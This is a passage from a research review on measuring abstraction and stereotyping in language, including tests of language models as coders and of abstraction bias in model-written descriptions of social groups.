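|---|---|---|---|---|
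| Human coders | 0.86 | −0.15 | 1.01 | 0.020 |
| VADER, LCM dictionary | 2.47 | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.092 |
| VADER, Syntax-LCM | 1.56 | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.118 |
| CoreNLP, LCM dictionary | 0.15 | −1.07 | 1.22 | 0.022 |
| CoreNLP, Syntax-LCM | 0.06 | −0.64 | 0.70 | 0.042 |

All four CoreNLP pipelines detected the interaction at the 0.05 threshold, and none of the VADER pipelines did. But the CoreNLP pipelines found a reliable bias only in writers given the unflattering account, while the human coders found one only in writers given the flattering account. A researcher using these pipelines would have concluded, contrary to the hand coding, that unflattering descriptions strongly affect how people write and flattering ones have no effect.

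The differences are closer to the human result than the separate indices are. VADER raised both indices and CoreNLP lowered both, so subtracting one index from the other removed much of the error. The two-group contrast also removes error that the groups share, so it should be more reliable than a single group's index when a program does the coding. The contrast would not help if the program made different errors for different groups.

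CoreNLP's advantage is also less certain than it appears from the significance tests. With about 75 texts, p-values of 0.022 and 0.092 are compatible with tools of equal quality, even though only the first is below the significance threshold. In a simpler one-tailed test of the indices, the VADER pipelines had p-values from 0.047 to 0.063, close to the threshold on either side. Collins and Boyd recommend CoreNLP with the LCM dictionary because its averages resemble the human ones more closely and its scores are easier to interpret than those of Syntax-LCM. They add that VADER may be preferable for social media.

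### The case for transparent methods

Collins and Boyd considered training an algorithm to imitate human coders, but objected that it would need a great deal of hand-coded text, which is hard to produce, and that it would be hard to see how the algorithm reached its decisions. Their pipelines follow the steps of a human coder and required no training on the texts. Another option is to instruct a language model to apply the coding scheme, which would not require thousands of coded examples either.

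The results from Yeomans give mixed support to this argument. For advice and plans, simple models trained on human ratings outperformed every existing measure, and the benefit of extra training data began to level off after about 500 texts. For descriptions, however, the trained model had a correlation of only 0.092 with the benchmark, compared with 0.264 for the LCM dictionary. Trained models also transferred badly. A model trained to rate the specificity of plans had a correlation of 0.733 with human ratings of plans from courses it had not seen, but −0.032 with the benchmark for descriptions. An algorithm trained on students' accounts of a fictional stranger might therefore fail on news stories or chatbot text.

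Transparency is useful because anyone who reads the formulas can work out that "Toronto" counts as a level 5 word, but the pipelines are only partly transparent. Seih and colleagues designed their dictionary for LIWC, a commercial, closed program. Yeomans notes that LIWC users cannot fully inspect how it processes text, and that papers using the part-of-speech version of the LCM do not always explain how they assigned words to categories. He rates Syntax-LCM as the most reproducible of the measures he tested because its code is public.

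### Text about several groups

Collins and Boyd acknowledge that their texts were unusually easy to code. Nearly every sentence was about the same man or his people, who were often the subject of a simple, active clause. They also tested only one small collection, and do not know whether the pipelines would perform equally well on other texts. They are building a larger collection of hand-coded texts to find out.

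Newspaper articles and many answers from language models mention several groups or contain passages about no group, so a researcher would first have to find the sentences about the group in question. Collins and Boyd argue that doing this by hand and leaving the rest to a program would still save time.

Selecting sentences does not separate the descriptions of two people who appear in the same one. "The gentle nurse calmed the violent visitor" praises the nurse and criticises the visitor. If "calmed" is coded as an interpretive action verb, the LCM dictionary gives the sentence a score of (4 + 5 + 2 + 4 + 5)/5 = 4.0, and the sentiment tool gives it one label. In a comparison of nurses and visitors, the pipeline would therefore count the same score under the same sentiment label for both groups. To avoid this, a program would have to link each verb and adjective to the person it describes,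 which none of the eight pipelines does.

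## Language models tested as coders of abstraction

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to label text according to a written coding scheme. The instructions can tell it to label only the words about one person. In "The gentle nurse calmed the violent visitor", for example, a judge asked about the nurse may be able to pick out "gentle" and ignore "violent". *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) tested five models with a scheme of this kind. The study aimed to find stereotypes in training text, not to measure the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB), but one item in its scheme is whether a description is abstract or concrete.

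### The framework behind the scheme

The scheme is based on the Social Categories and Stereotypes Communication (SCSC) framework, which Beukeboom and Burgers developed to connect research on the labels people use for groups with research on how they describe behaviour. The framework relates wording to three aspects of how people think about a category. Entitativity is how far they see it as a real, coherent group. Stereotype content is what they expect its members to be like and do. Essentialism is the belief that these characteristics are fixed.

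Both labels and descriptions can strengthen beliefs about social groups. A noun such as "Asians" makes people seem more like a unit than an adjective applied to one person does, and abstract descriptions make behaviour seem more permanent. Beukeboom and Burgers describe a cycle in which people's beliefs affect their wording, which then passes those beliefs on.

The framework also distinguishes what one person did on one occasion, what that person is generally like, and what a whole group is like. Stereotypes spread mainly through statements about whole groups. LCM level is therefore only one of several relevant features of a sentence.

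### One description coded by the scheme

Görge and colleagues turned the framework into eleven questions. They left out irony and negation to keep the coding as objective as possible. One text in their test set begins "The grandmother spent much of her time gossiping" and adds that she often told strangers personal information. The human coders answered the main questions as follows:

| Item | Possible answers | Answer |
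|---|---|---|
| Label for a person or group | Free text | "The grandmother" |
| Target | Specified, generic | Specified |
| Connotation of the label | Negative, neutral, positive | Neutral |
| Grammatical form of the label | Noun, other | Noun |
| Scope of the label | Whole group, subset, individual | Individual |
| Kind of information | Behaviour in one situation, enduring characteristic, other | Enduring characteristic |
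| Wording of the information | Abstract, concrete | Concrete |
| Explanation for the behaviour | Yes, no | No |
| Signal words | Typical, exceptional, none | Typical |

The LCM dictionary would count "grandmother" and "time" as level 5 nouns. Under the scheme, the coder treats "grandmother" as the label and copies out what the text says about her before judging it. In a separate item for the kind of information, the coder records that "much of her time" makes the gossiping a habit, although the wording is concrete.

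The scheme is cruder than the LCM in other ways. It has two levels of abstraction instead of four or five. The prompt's examples of abstract wording are state verbs and adjectives, and its examples of concrete wording are descriptive action verbs. It does not mention interpretive action verbs such as "help" or nouns such as "bully". If a sentence mentions several people, the prompt limits the judge to the most important label, so the judge would code either the nurse or the visitor. An auditor could run the prompt once for each person, but Görge and colleagues did not test this.

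### How accurately the models coded

The test used 100 sentences from CrowS-Pairs, a public collection of sentences that online workers wrote to express stereotypes about disadvantaged groups. Görge and colleagues chose sentences about gender or race and excluded those that earlier reviewers had found faulty. Two people coded the sentences separately and settled their differences by discussion. Their agreement before discussion, measured by kappa, was 0.96 overall and 0.93 for the abstract-or-concrete item, where they disagreed most.

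The models received the same questions with worked examples. Accuracy rose strongly from one to six examples, then fell slightly with three more that covered unusual cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each item.

| Item | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4 | Range for the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a label | 94.5 | 96.7 | 87.8 to 93.4 |
| Target | 86.8 | 92.3 | 75.8 to 80.0 |
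| Connotation of the label | 74.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 to 65.6 |
| Grammatical form | 90.1 | 87.9 | 78.0 to 83.5 |
| Scope of the label | 81.3 | 86.8 | 65.6 to 73.6 |
| Kind of information | 75.8 | 74.7 | 52.7 to 61.1 |
| Abstract or concrete | 71.4 | 67.0 | 52.7 to 56.0 |
| Explanation | 78.0 | 73.6 | 57.1 to 64.4 |
| Signal words | 72.5 | 83.5 | 54.9 to 59.3 |
| Mean | 81 | 83 | |

Both of the best models were least accurate on the abstract-or-concrete item. Their percentages correspond to 91 sentences, not 100. Llama-3.3-70B coded 65 of them correctly and GPT-4 coded 61. With so few sentences, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

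The models' accuracy also looks closer to the human agreement than it is, because kappa, unlike accuracy, corrects for chance. The item had three possible answers, including "not applicable". If all three were equally common, an accuracy of 71% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.57, and a less even distribution would usually lower the kappa further.

Görge and colleagues found that the models had trouble considering only the verbs and adjectives in a description. When asked for the connotation of a label, the models often judged the mood of the whole sentence instead. This is a serious weakness for an audit, since the main reason to use an LLM judge rather than a dictionary is to restrict coding to the relevant words. None of the nine scores measures whether a model copied out the right words, so it is unclear whether the models chose the wrong words or misclassified the right ones.

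The human coding is also questionable in places. The prompt gives "they are not able to do something" as an example of abstract wording. The coders accordingly labelled "Women don't know how to drive" as abstract, but they applied the label "concrete" to a sentence claiming that Asians can't drive. They also coded "Ben's mom said no because Jeremy is black" as describing concrete behaviour in one situation, although the sentence reports nothing that Jeremy did. Some of the answers counted as model errors may therefore be defensible.

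### How much abstraction counts in the stereotype score

Görge and colleagues also combined the items into a score for how strongly a sentence expresses a stereotype. They used human rankings from Yang Liu's *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024), in which people repeatedly compared sets of four stereotyped sentences. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each sentence's rank score from its codes:

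predicted strength = β₀ + β₁A₁ + … + βₙAₙ

Each A is 1 if the coder gave a particular answer and 0 otherwise, and each β is the weight of that answer. A sentence without a label scores zero. Some items overlapped, so Görge and colleagues merged the target with the scope of the label, and the kind of information with the abstract-or-concrete item. They dropped signal words, whose weight had the opposite sign from what they expected, possibly because such words were rare in the sample.

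They report that the scope of the label had the most influence, followed by its connotation and the merged item on content. The paper's coded examples make it possible to separate the two parts of that merged item, by comparing sentences whose codes differ in only one relevant respect:

| Change in the coding | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| From an individual to a whole group | +0.060 |
| From an explanation to no explanation | +0.055 |
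| From behaviour in one situation to an enduring characteristic, both in concrete words | +0.038 |
| From concrete to abstract words for an enduring characteristic | +0.001 |

Describing an enduring characteristic in abstract words therefore adds almost nothing to the score. The score cannot replace an abstraction score, because two texts could differ greatly in LCM level and receive nearly the same result. The sample was small and the coding of this item was doubtful, so abstraction may still affect how strong a stereotype seems.

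The February 2025 version of the paper also appears to contain an error in its table of indicators. For the kind of information, the arrows mark behaviour in one situation as strengthening essentialism and enduring characteristics as weakening it, but the paper's text and the fitted weights imply the reverse. The arrows for abstract and concrete wording agree with the text. A coding scheme built from the table would need only the arrows for the kind of information swapped.

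The regression's predictions differed from the human scores by 0.05 on average, but the human scores range only from about 0.35 to 0.7. For the 26 coded examples in the paper's appendix, the average error is 0.07, compared with 0.08 for guessing the mean human score every time. These examples may be unusually difficult, since Görge and colleagues used some of them to illustrate disagreements.

Much of the remaining error comes from content, which the scheme mostly leaves out. The regression gave 0.514 to both a sentence praising Jamal's "real athletic play" and the one about Jeremy, while their human scores were 0.324 and 0.626, respectively.

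### Sentences that contain no stereotype

Every sentence in the 2025 test expressed a stereotype, so the results cannot show how often a judge would misclassify neutral sentences. A judge that classified every sentence as describing a lasting trait would make few mistakes on this sample but would be useless on ordinary text.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, applied a revised scheme to text from news, websites and Wikipedia. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, first picked out possible stereotypes. Llama-3.3-70B then coded their features. Any sentence whose score exceeded a threshold counted as a strong stereotype, and the researchers removed it from the text. To test the procedure, they had people label 134 sentences, of which 31 were somewhat or very stereotyping. The published accuracy, precision and recall correspond to the following counts,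 which fit 30 stereotyping sentences slightly better than 31:

| Procedure | Stereotyping sentences flagged, out of 30 | Other sentences flagged, out of 104 | Share of flagged sentences that were stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 26 | 38 | 41% |
| Both steps, threshold 0.69 | 18 | 15 | 55% |

The second step removed more than half of the false alarms but also lost eight of the stereotypes the first step had found. Overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, although answering "no stereotype" every time would have scored about 77%. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the procedure would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

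One false alarm was "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which scored 0.723 although it only places a man in several groups and attributes no trait or behaviour to him. The LCM dictionary contains a similar error, classing "elderly" as a description of character. In this follow-up, Görge and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to miscoded features and partly to context, such as sentences that reject a stereotype.

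The selection of the 134 sentences affects both kinds of error. Four models first coded 10,000 random sentences, and the sample was drawn to include similar numbers of sentences flagged by none, one, two, three and all four models. Sentences on which the models disagreed were therefore much more common in the sample than in ordinary text, so the 14% false-alarm rate is probably higher than the rate in general use. In the full collection, the procedure flagged only 2.8% of the sentences that mentioned a relevant group.

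Missed stereotypes are harder to count. Two of the four models used to select the sample were also part of the procedure being tested. Sentences that none of the four flagged probably made up most of the 10,000, but the sample included only 30 of them, and a stereotype that all four models overlooked could enter the sample only among those 30. The test may therefore overstate how well the procedure finds stereotypes.

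These figures are for stereotypes as a whole, not for abstraction. But the revised scheme adds an item on whether the behaviour or characteristic is positive, neutral or negative. Combined with the abstract-or-concrete item, this gives a rough equivalent of the bias index, the share of positive descriptions that are abstract minus the share of negative descriptions that are abstract. Unlike autoLIB, the scheme ties both labels to the same person.

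### Newer models on a related task

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama-3.3-70B from 2024, so newer models may code abstraction better. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a different task that requires some similar distinctions. Children and adults had told stories from pictures, and coders had to decide which of 17 story elements each story contained. In one story, a dog wants some sausages, grabs them and eats them. Coders had to distinguish the wish, the attempt and the result, much as LCM coders distinguish a state from an action.

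Two trained people coded 64 stories with a kappa of 0.872. Agreement with these coders was 0.794 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.751 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.725 for Qwen3-max-preview, but only 0.530 for a smaller model that researchers can run on their own hardware. Attempts were the hardest element for both people and models, with a kappa of 0.73 between the two people and 0.63 between them and DeepSeek-R1. These results suggest that a good model can make fairly fine distinctions of meaning, but they do not show how well it would assign LCM levels.

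Zhao and colleagues also found that the models were less reliable on stories by young adults, whose wording was more varied. The sample included only three young adults, so this is weak evidence, but the possibility matters for an audit. If a chatbot describes one group in plain sentences and another in elaborate ones, a judge may code the two sets of descriptions with different accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 code their full collection of 414 stories, then had people check every file. They estimate that this took 24 hours instead of 69. An abstraction audit could work the same way, although people who see a model's answer first may accept mistakes they would not have made themselves.

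### A language model judging another model's text

Using a language model to look for bias in text by a similar model is partly circular, because both may have learned the same associations. In their first paper, Görge and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using the judging model only to identify features of language. This is a good safeguard for identifying whether a label is a noun, but a weaker one for classifying behaviour as a passing act or an enduring characteristic. A model that associates women with caring might code "comforted the child" as an enduring characteristic when the text describes a woman but as a passing act when it describes a man, and the audit would then report a difference that is not in the text.

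Shared associations can also hide a real bias. In the follow-up, the judge is prompted to decide whether a sentence expresses beliefs about a group or factual information. If the writer and the judge have both learned a stereotype as fact, the judge may classify it as factual information.

Even errors unrelated to the group can shrink the measured gap. Suppose that 60% of the descriptions of one group and 40% of the descriptions of another are abstract, and that a judge codes 70% of both abstract and concrete descriptions correctly. It would code 54% and 46% as abstract, shrinking the gap from 20 percentage points to 8. Errors that differ by group can also create a gap where there is none. Suppose that half the descriptions of women and half the descriptions of men are abstract, and that the judge mistakes a tenth of the concrete descriptions of women for abstract ones but codes all other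 descriptions correctly. It would code 55% of the descriptions of women and 50% of the descriptions of men as abstract. An auditor therefore needs to know the judge's accuracy for each group, not just on average.

A simple check is to give the judge the same sentence twice, changing only the group. If its abstraction codes differ consistently between the two versions, the difference comes from the judge. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers can vary. Görge and colleagues ran their test only once because of cost. The check would miss errors that affect both versions equally. To find those, people would have to code a random sample of the descriptions of each group without seeing the judge's answers.

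## A controlled experiment on abstraction in model output

Sommerauer and colleagues ran the most direct test of the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB) in text by language models. They had six models write short descriptions of people and varied whether the behaviour fitted a stereotype of the person's group. A model with the LEB should describe a punctual German more abstractly than an unpunctual one. The researchers found hardly any difference, and telling the models to write as particular kinds of people changed little. They still concluded that all the descriptions were stereotyped, which does not follow from their data.

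### Stereotypes that people report about themselves

The stereotypes came from a Reddit thread that asked people which stereotype about them was completely accurate. Sommerauer and colleagues collected 867 comments, most of them in the form "I am [group] and I [attribute]", and marked the group and attribute in each. Agreement among the three coders on a sample of 100 items was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The researchers removed hateful and obviously sarcastic comments and merged attributes with the same meaning, such as "can't drive" and "not good at driving". This left 710 group-attribute pairs, which they named Self-Stereo.

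The pairs combine 211 groups with 543 attributes. Nationality or place of origin accounts for 241 pairs, gender for 138 and race for 119. The rest concern age, profession, ability, star signs and miscellaneous groups such as Jeep owners. Examples include a Canadian who apologises a lot and a middle-aged woman who has two cats.

People mention these stereotypes of their own accord, but nobody measured how widely others hold them, whereas Maass and her colleagues did so for Italian regions. An average over all 710 pairs could hide an effect that occurs only for the best-known stereotypes.

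The LEB also requires the model itself to have the expectation. Sommerauer and colleagues tested for this with sentences such as "I am ___ and I am always on time". The best model filled in the same group as the Reddit comment about 14% of the time, and 11% when the attribute was negated. When the models had to supply the attribute for a given group, none matched the comment more than about 2% of the time. The researchers take these results as further evidence that fill-in-the-blank tests reveal stereotypes poorly. The scoring was strict, since "Swiss" would count as a wrong answer to the sentence about punctuality. But the experiment still lacks independent evidence that the models expected Germans to be punctual. If they did not, the LEB predicts no difference in wording, so finding none is little evidence about whether models have the bias.

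### One prompt in three versions

The researchers asked each model for a short text about an individual and told it to use its knowledge, to leave out any introduction or summary, and always to answer. Only the end of the prompt differed between conditions:

| Condition | End of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical | "who is: 'German' and with the following characteristic: 'always on time'" |
| Negated | "who is: 'German' and who does not have the following characteristic: 'always on time'" |
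| Random | "who is: 'German' and with the following characteristic: 'hates mice'" |

The six models all date from 2024. Three were Llama models from Meta, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three were Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so each model produced one text per prompt.

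Each model wrote about every pair as an ordinary AI assistant and again under 11 persona prompts, which are instructions to write as a particular kind of person. Seven personas were political (centrist, conservative, liberal, libertarian, progressive, socialist and anarchist) and four were generational, from Baby Boomers to Gen Z. With 710 pairs, three conditions, 12 prompts and six models, the main comparison covers about 153,000 texts.

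### Three measures in place of LCM levels

Instead of coding LCM levels by hand, Sommerauer and colleagues used three automatic measures and kept the results separate.

Concreteness is the average human rating of a text's nouns, verbs, adjectives and set phrases, from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). Specificity covers only nouns and adjectives. For nouns, it depends on WordNet, a database that arranges English words under broader terms:

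specificity = (1 + d) / 20

Here d is the number of broader terms above the noun, so a noun with seven of them scores 8/20 = 0.4. The published scores run from 1 to 5, so the researchers must have rescaled this fraction. A separate formula gives an adjective a higher score if it has fewer synonyms, antonyms and meanings. The researchers left out verbs because WordNet's verb hierarchy is shallow, although verbs make up three of the LCM's levels.

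The third measure is the share of negation words such as "not". It comes from research on the negation bias, the tendency to use negations when describing behaviour that contradicts a stereotype. If the models had these biases, all three measures should be lowest for stereotypical attributes.

### Small differences in opposite directions

The table shows the average scores under the assistant prompt.

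| Model | Concreteness: stereotypical | Negated | Random | Specificity: stereotypical | Negated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 2.18 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Llama 8B | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.06 | 2.12 | 2.17 | 2.14 |
| Llama 70B | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.04 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Qwen 3B | 2.86 | 2.79 | 2.84 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.10 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 2.11 |
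| Qwen 72B | 2.99 | 2.93 | 2.96 | 2.09 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The figures for Llama 8B come from the appendix because the paper's summary table gives this model the same nine scores as Llama 70B, evidently a copying error. The table therefore omits the largest difference in specificity, the rise from 2.12 to 2.17, which the researchers report as statistically significant.

Only four differences in concreteness were significant, all between the stereotypical and negated conditions. The smallest Llama model wrote more concretely when the stereotype was negated, as the LEB predicts, but all three Qwen models wrote less concretely. Even the largest difference, 0.10, is slight. Replacing one word rated 2.5 with one rated 4.5 would produce it in a text with 20 rated words.

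The random condition allows a fairer comparison because its prompt has the same structure as the stereotypical one. Across the assistant and persona prompts, the Llama models wrote more concretely about random attributes than about stereotypical ones in 35 of 36 cases, with one tie, while the Qwen models never did. The researchers drew three random attributes for each group, and all three draws gave similar results. On average, the Llama models' texts were about 0.04 to 0.08 points more concrete for random attributes, while the Qwen models' texts were up to 0.02 points less concrete.

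The Llama models may therefore have a very weak LEB. The 36 cases are not independent tests, since they use the same pairs and only three models. Under the assistant prompt, the researchers found no significant difference between the stereotypical and random conditions, but they used the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of texts as unrelated. Each group appears in both conditions, so a test that compared the two descriptions of the same group would have been better at detecting a small difference.

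Specificity shifted in the predicted direction in both families. The negated texts were at least as specific as the stereotypical ones in all 72 combinations of model and prompt. However, the difference never exceeded 0.05, and the negated texts were shorter, so the difference may be unrelated to expectations.

Refusals removed some of the most sensitive texts. As an assistant, Llama 3B refused 29 of the 710 stereotypical requests and 32 of the random ones, but only one of the negated ones. Refusals were more common for minorities and protected groups. The paper's main text reports a refusal rate below 1% for the Llama models, but its table lists rates of 4.1% for this model in the stereotypical condition and 4.5% in the random condition.

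### What the personas changed

In the Llama models, the choice of persona often affected concreteness more than the stereotype did. Llama 70B's concreteness score on stereotypical attributes was 3.00 as an assistant, 2.84 on average with a political persona and 2.76 as a libertarian. The libertarian score may be lower because that persona brings in words like "liberty" and "responsibility", which reduce concreteness whether or not they describe anyone's character. Scores with generational personas were close to the assistant's. Persona had less effect on the Qwen models.

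Personas also changed the gap between conditions. Negating the stereotype raised the concreteness of Llama 70B's texts by 0.03 points under the assistant prompt, but by 0.09 with political personas and 0.12 with generational ones. For Qwen 72B, negation lowered concreteness by 0.06 points under the assistant prompt, but this drop disappeared with personas.

Text length may explain both changes. Llama 70B's assistant texts averaged 132 tokens (words or pieces of words) for stereotypical attributes and 105 for negated ones. With personas, the averages were 136 and 70. Qwen 72B's persona texts were also much shorter for negated attributes. If the models tend to begin with facts and end with general remarks about character, shorter texts will be more concrete on average, regardless of the model's associations with the group.

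To see whether personas affected content, the researchers read 720 texts by the two largest models, covering ten pairs. They rated how similar each persona's text was to the assistant's, from 1 (different) to 5 (the same). The average was 2.7 for stereotypical attributes, 2.3 for random ones and 3.2 for negated ones. The personas therefore changed the content of the models' writing about people more than its level of abstraction.

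All these texts were positive in tone. Some praised members of marginalised groups for their "resilience to hardship", which the researchers consider a subtle stereotype. An abstraction score would not detect it, because the stereotype lies in the choice of topic. Such texts also can't be used to test for the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB), because a bias index can't be calculated without criticism.

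### Personas from the group described

Three of the generations also appear among the groups in Self-Stereo, so the researchers could check whether a model with a Millennial persona describes Millennials differently. They reported results for the two largest models and found no effect. For stereotypical attributes, the table compares the concreteness of the in-group persona's texts with the average for the other three generational personas.

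| Group described | Model | In-group persona | Other generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | Llama 70B | 3.02 | 3.04 |
| Gen X | Llama 70B | 2.73 | 2.78 |
| Gen Z | Llama 70B | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| Millennials | Qwen 72B | 2.88 | 2.91 |
| Gen X | Qwen 72B | 2.68 | 2.69 |
| Gen Z | Qwen 72B | 2.73 | 2.87 |

All six comparisons lean towards lower concreteness for the in-group persona. The researchers had expected the opposite, citing the palio study, but the LIB predicts higher concreteness for the in-group only when the behaviour described is bad. The models' texts were apparently all flattering, so the LIB would predict lower concreteness here.

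However, the samples are far too small to support this. The reported average lengths are all whole numbers or halves for Gen X and whole numbers or thirds for Gen Z, so each average probably comes from only two texts for Gen X and three for Gen Z. For random attributes, the pattern reversed for Gen X, whose in-group persona wrote more concretely than the others, by 0.29 points in Llama 70B and 0.17 in Qwen 72B. Differences of this size in both directions are expected with only two texts, so the experiment can neither confirm nor rule out an in-group effect.

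### Whether a uniform level of abstraction is a bias

Sommerauer and colleagues found no difference between conditions and concluded that all the texts "present a level of abstraction that conveys stereotyped, biased descriptions". But the LEB is a difference in abstraction between descriptions of expected and unexpected behaviour, so it does not set a level above which a description is stereotyped. If a model describes a German who hates mice as abstractly as one who is always on time, the level of abstraction does not show whether the model stereotypes Germans.

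The average concreteness of about 3 is also unremarkable, because it is around the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also describe the Reddit comments, at 3.35, as "relatively concrete", yet say this confirms their stereotypical nature, in line with the LCM and the LEB. If fairly concrete comments and less concrete model texts both count as evidence of stereotyping, it is hard to think of a score that would count against it.

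A uniformly abstract style could still be harmful. The experiments on readers suggest that abstract wording makes behaviour seem more a matter of character, and a model could create this impression of every group it describes. But showing harm would require evidence that these texts affect readers this way, or at least that they attribute more behaviour to character than descriptions written by people do.

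The Reddit comments can't provide that comparison. They average 27 tokens, while the assistant texts for stereotypical attributes average between 45 and 132. The commenters were writing about themselves and often only named things, as in "I love hockey, snow, and maple syrup". The models had to describe a stranger from one attribute, which invites general remarks. The comments also include only stereotypical attributes, so they can't show whether people would have written differently in the other two conditions. A proper baseline would come from people who answered the same prompts.

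One of the published comparisons with this baseline is also wrong. The paper states that the Qwen models' texts were 1.21 points less concrete than the comments, but the averages it gives, 2.92 for the Qwen texts and 3.35 for the comments, differ by only 0.43. The researchers may have mistakenly subtracted 2.14, the average specificity of the Llama texts, from 3.35, which gives 1.21. The concreteness gap reported for the Llama texts, 0.29, is correct. The corrected Qwen gap is much closer to this figure, so there is less reason to think the Qwen models write unusually abstractly.

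### How much choice the prompt left

Participants in the cartoon experiments saw an act and had to choose words for it, whereas the models were given the words. "Always on time" already generalises over many occasions, and the prompt labels it a "characteristic", as it does even hating mice. The LEB concerns the choice between "He came at nine" and "He is punctual", and that choice had largely been made before the model began to write. Asking for a text about someone's characteristic may leave as little room for bias as asking people to sum up a town did in Lazzarato's experiments.

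After "always on time", a model could still describe a man waiting on an empty platform or list virtues such as discipline and reliability. The LEB predicts more of the second kind of text when the attribute is stereotypical, and the experiment could have detected this. But fixing the most important words in advance leaves less room for a difference, so the result is only weak evidence that the models lack the bias. To match the human experiments more closely, researchers could tell the model that Klaus arrived at 8:58 for a nine o'clock meeting, change only his nationality, and ask for a one-sentence description of him.

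The negated condition is also a problem because it specifies only what the person is not like. A German who is not always on time might be late every day or once a year, so the model has to invent the details. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) avoids this in its test material by using opposites. A language model rewrote each stereotype with the same group and sentence structure, so that "are lazy" became "are hardworking". The equivalent in the abstraction experiment would be a German who is always late.

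Supplying a negation in the prompt also undermines the third measure. In *The Negation Bias*, Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus studied which wording people prefer. Under the assistant prompt, the models used negations almost only in the negated condition, where the prompt already contained "does not have", so they may have been repeating it. The random condition can't test the negation bias either, because hating mice does not contradict any stereotype of Germans.

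### Whether concreteness can replace LCM coding

A concreteness score depends heavily on the objects a text mentions, which LCM coders ignore. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) gives an average rating of 4.34 for nouns that name entities other than people, and 2.91 for verbs. In a text with 50 rated words, replacing five average verbs with five average nouns of this kind would raise concreteness by 5 × (4.34 − 2.91)/50 = 0.14, more than any difference between conditions under the assistant prompt. The new nouns could be "clock", "train" and "suitcase", so the person described might seem no more of an individual than before.

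Conversely, replacing "He is punctual" with "He helps his colleagues" lowers the LCM level by two, but the new sentence is no easier to picture. The small differences that Sommerauer and colleagues found are therefore compatible with larger differences in LCM level, or with none. They published their data and code, so human coders could still assign LCM levels to a sample of the texts to check whether the null result depends on the choice of measure.

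Concreteness also complicates comparisons between women and men, because terms associated with women tend to be more concrete. Guilbeault and Desikan used 12 language models to calculate how strongly some 100,000 English words and phrases are associated with men or women. The 10% most associated with women averaged 3.42 for concreteness, and the 10% most associated with men averaged 2.83. Across all the terms, the correlation between concreteness and association with men was modest, at −0.17 on average. The pattern remained when they left out words for people and compared terms within the same subject area, such as food or communication.

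A model that chose stereotypically feminine topics for women could therefore appear to describe women more concretely, even if it made just as many claims about their character. This would be a serious problem for an auditor who used the same measure to compare groups, but it matters little for the experiment on Self-Stereo, which compared descriptions of the same groups across conditions.

### Other controlled tests

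Wang, Sommerauer and Bloem (2025), in *The Negation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for the negation bias by measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, instead of having models write anything. A sentence has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, and a lower perplexity if the model gives the words higher probabilities. They compared the perplexity of negated and affirmative versions of sentences that agreed with a stereotype or contradicted it.

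The researchers tested eight models and found the negation bias in those that predict text one word after another, as chatbots do. They found no evidence of it in encoder models, which are built to analyse text and can use the words on both sides of a gap. The result suggests that the near absence of negations in the Self-Stereo experiment may come from its design. Because the researchers wrote both versions, the prompt did not favour either wording. But perplexity shows only which wording a model assigns a higher probability, and a chatbot that assigns a high probability to "not smart" after a certain group's name may never produce it in an answer.

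Guilbeault and Desikan also analysed existing word-association data from people and three language models, Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral. The people and models had been asked for the first three words that came to mind for cue words, of which there were thousands. More abstract cues tended to elicit words more strongly associated with men. The average correlation between a cue's concreteness and its responses' association with men was −0.18 for people and between −0.14 and −0.22 for the models.

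This shows that models link abstraction with gender about as strongly as people do. But the researchers varied the abstraction of the cues and measured gender, whereas a test of the LEB would vary the person described and measure abstraction. The cues were also everyday words of all kinds, not accounts of behaviour, so the result does not show that a model would call a man "brave" but say that a woman "climbed the ladder".

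No later experiment appears to have varied the group or the expectation and measured abstraction in text by newer models, so it is still unclear whether current chatbots show the LIB or the LEB.

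## Related measures applied to large samples of model output

No large audit appears to have coded model output for LCM level. Researchers have measured features that a program can detect more easily, such as statements about whole groups, positive sentiment and language about taking charge. These features can show differences in how models describe people, but they cannot replace an abstraction score.

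### Generalisations about cultural groups

In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) audited language models' answers to everyday questions linked to seven countries. They collected about 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit forums and put each one to Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Gemma 3 12B (2025) and Ministral 3 14B (2025), producing about 1.1 million responses. All three are small models that anyone can download, so the results may not hold for the leading chatbots.

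The audit method, called FRANZ, uses LLM judges to label whether a response takes an insider's or outsider's perspective, whether it generalises about a group, whether it sounds human, and whether it follows Grice's norms of conversation. The judge for generalising language is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It labels a response "generalizing" if any part of it attributes a property, behaviour or tendency to a cultural group, such as a nationality or an ethnic group.

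The judge's prompt tells it to assume that a response does not generalise unless the wording shows otherwise. It should ignore statistics and statements softened by words like "some" or "many", but a disclaimer elsewhere in the response does not excuse a generalisation. These rules have little to do with LCM level, as four invented sentences show:

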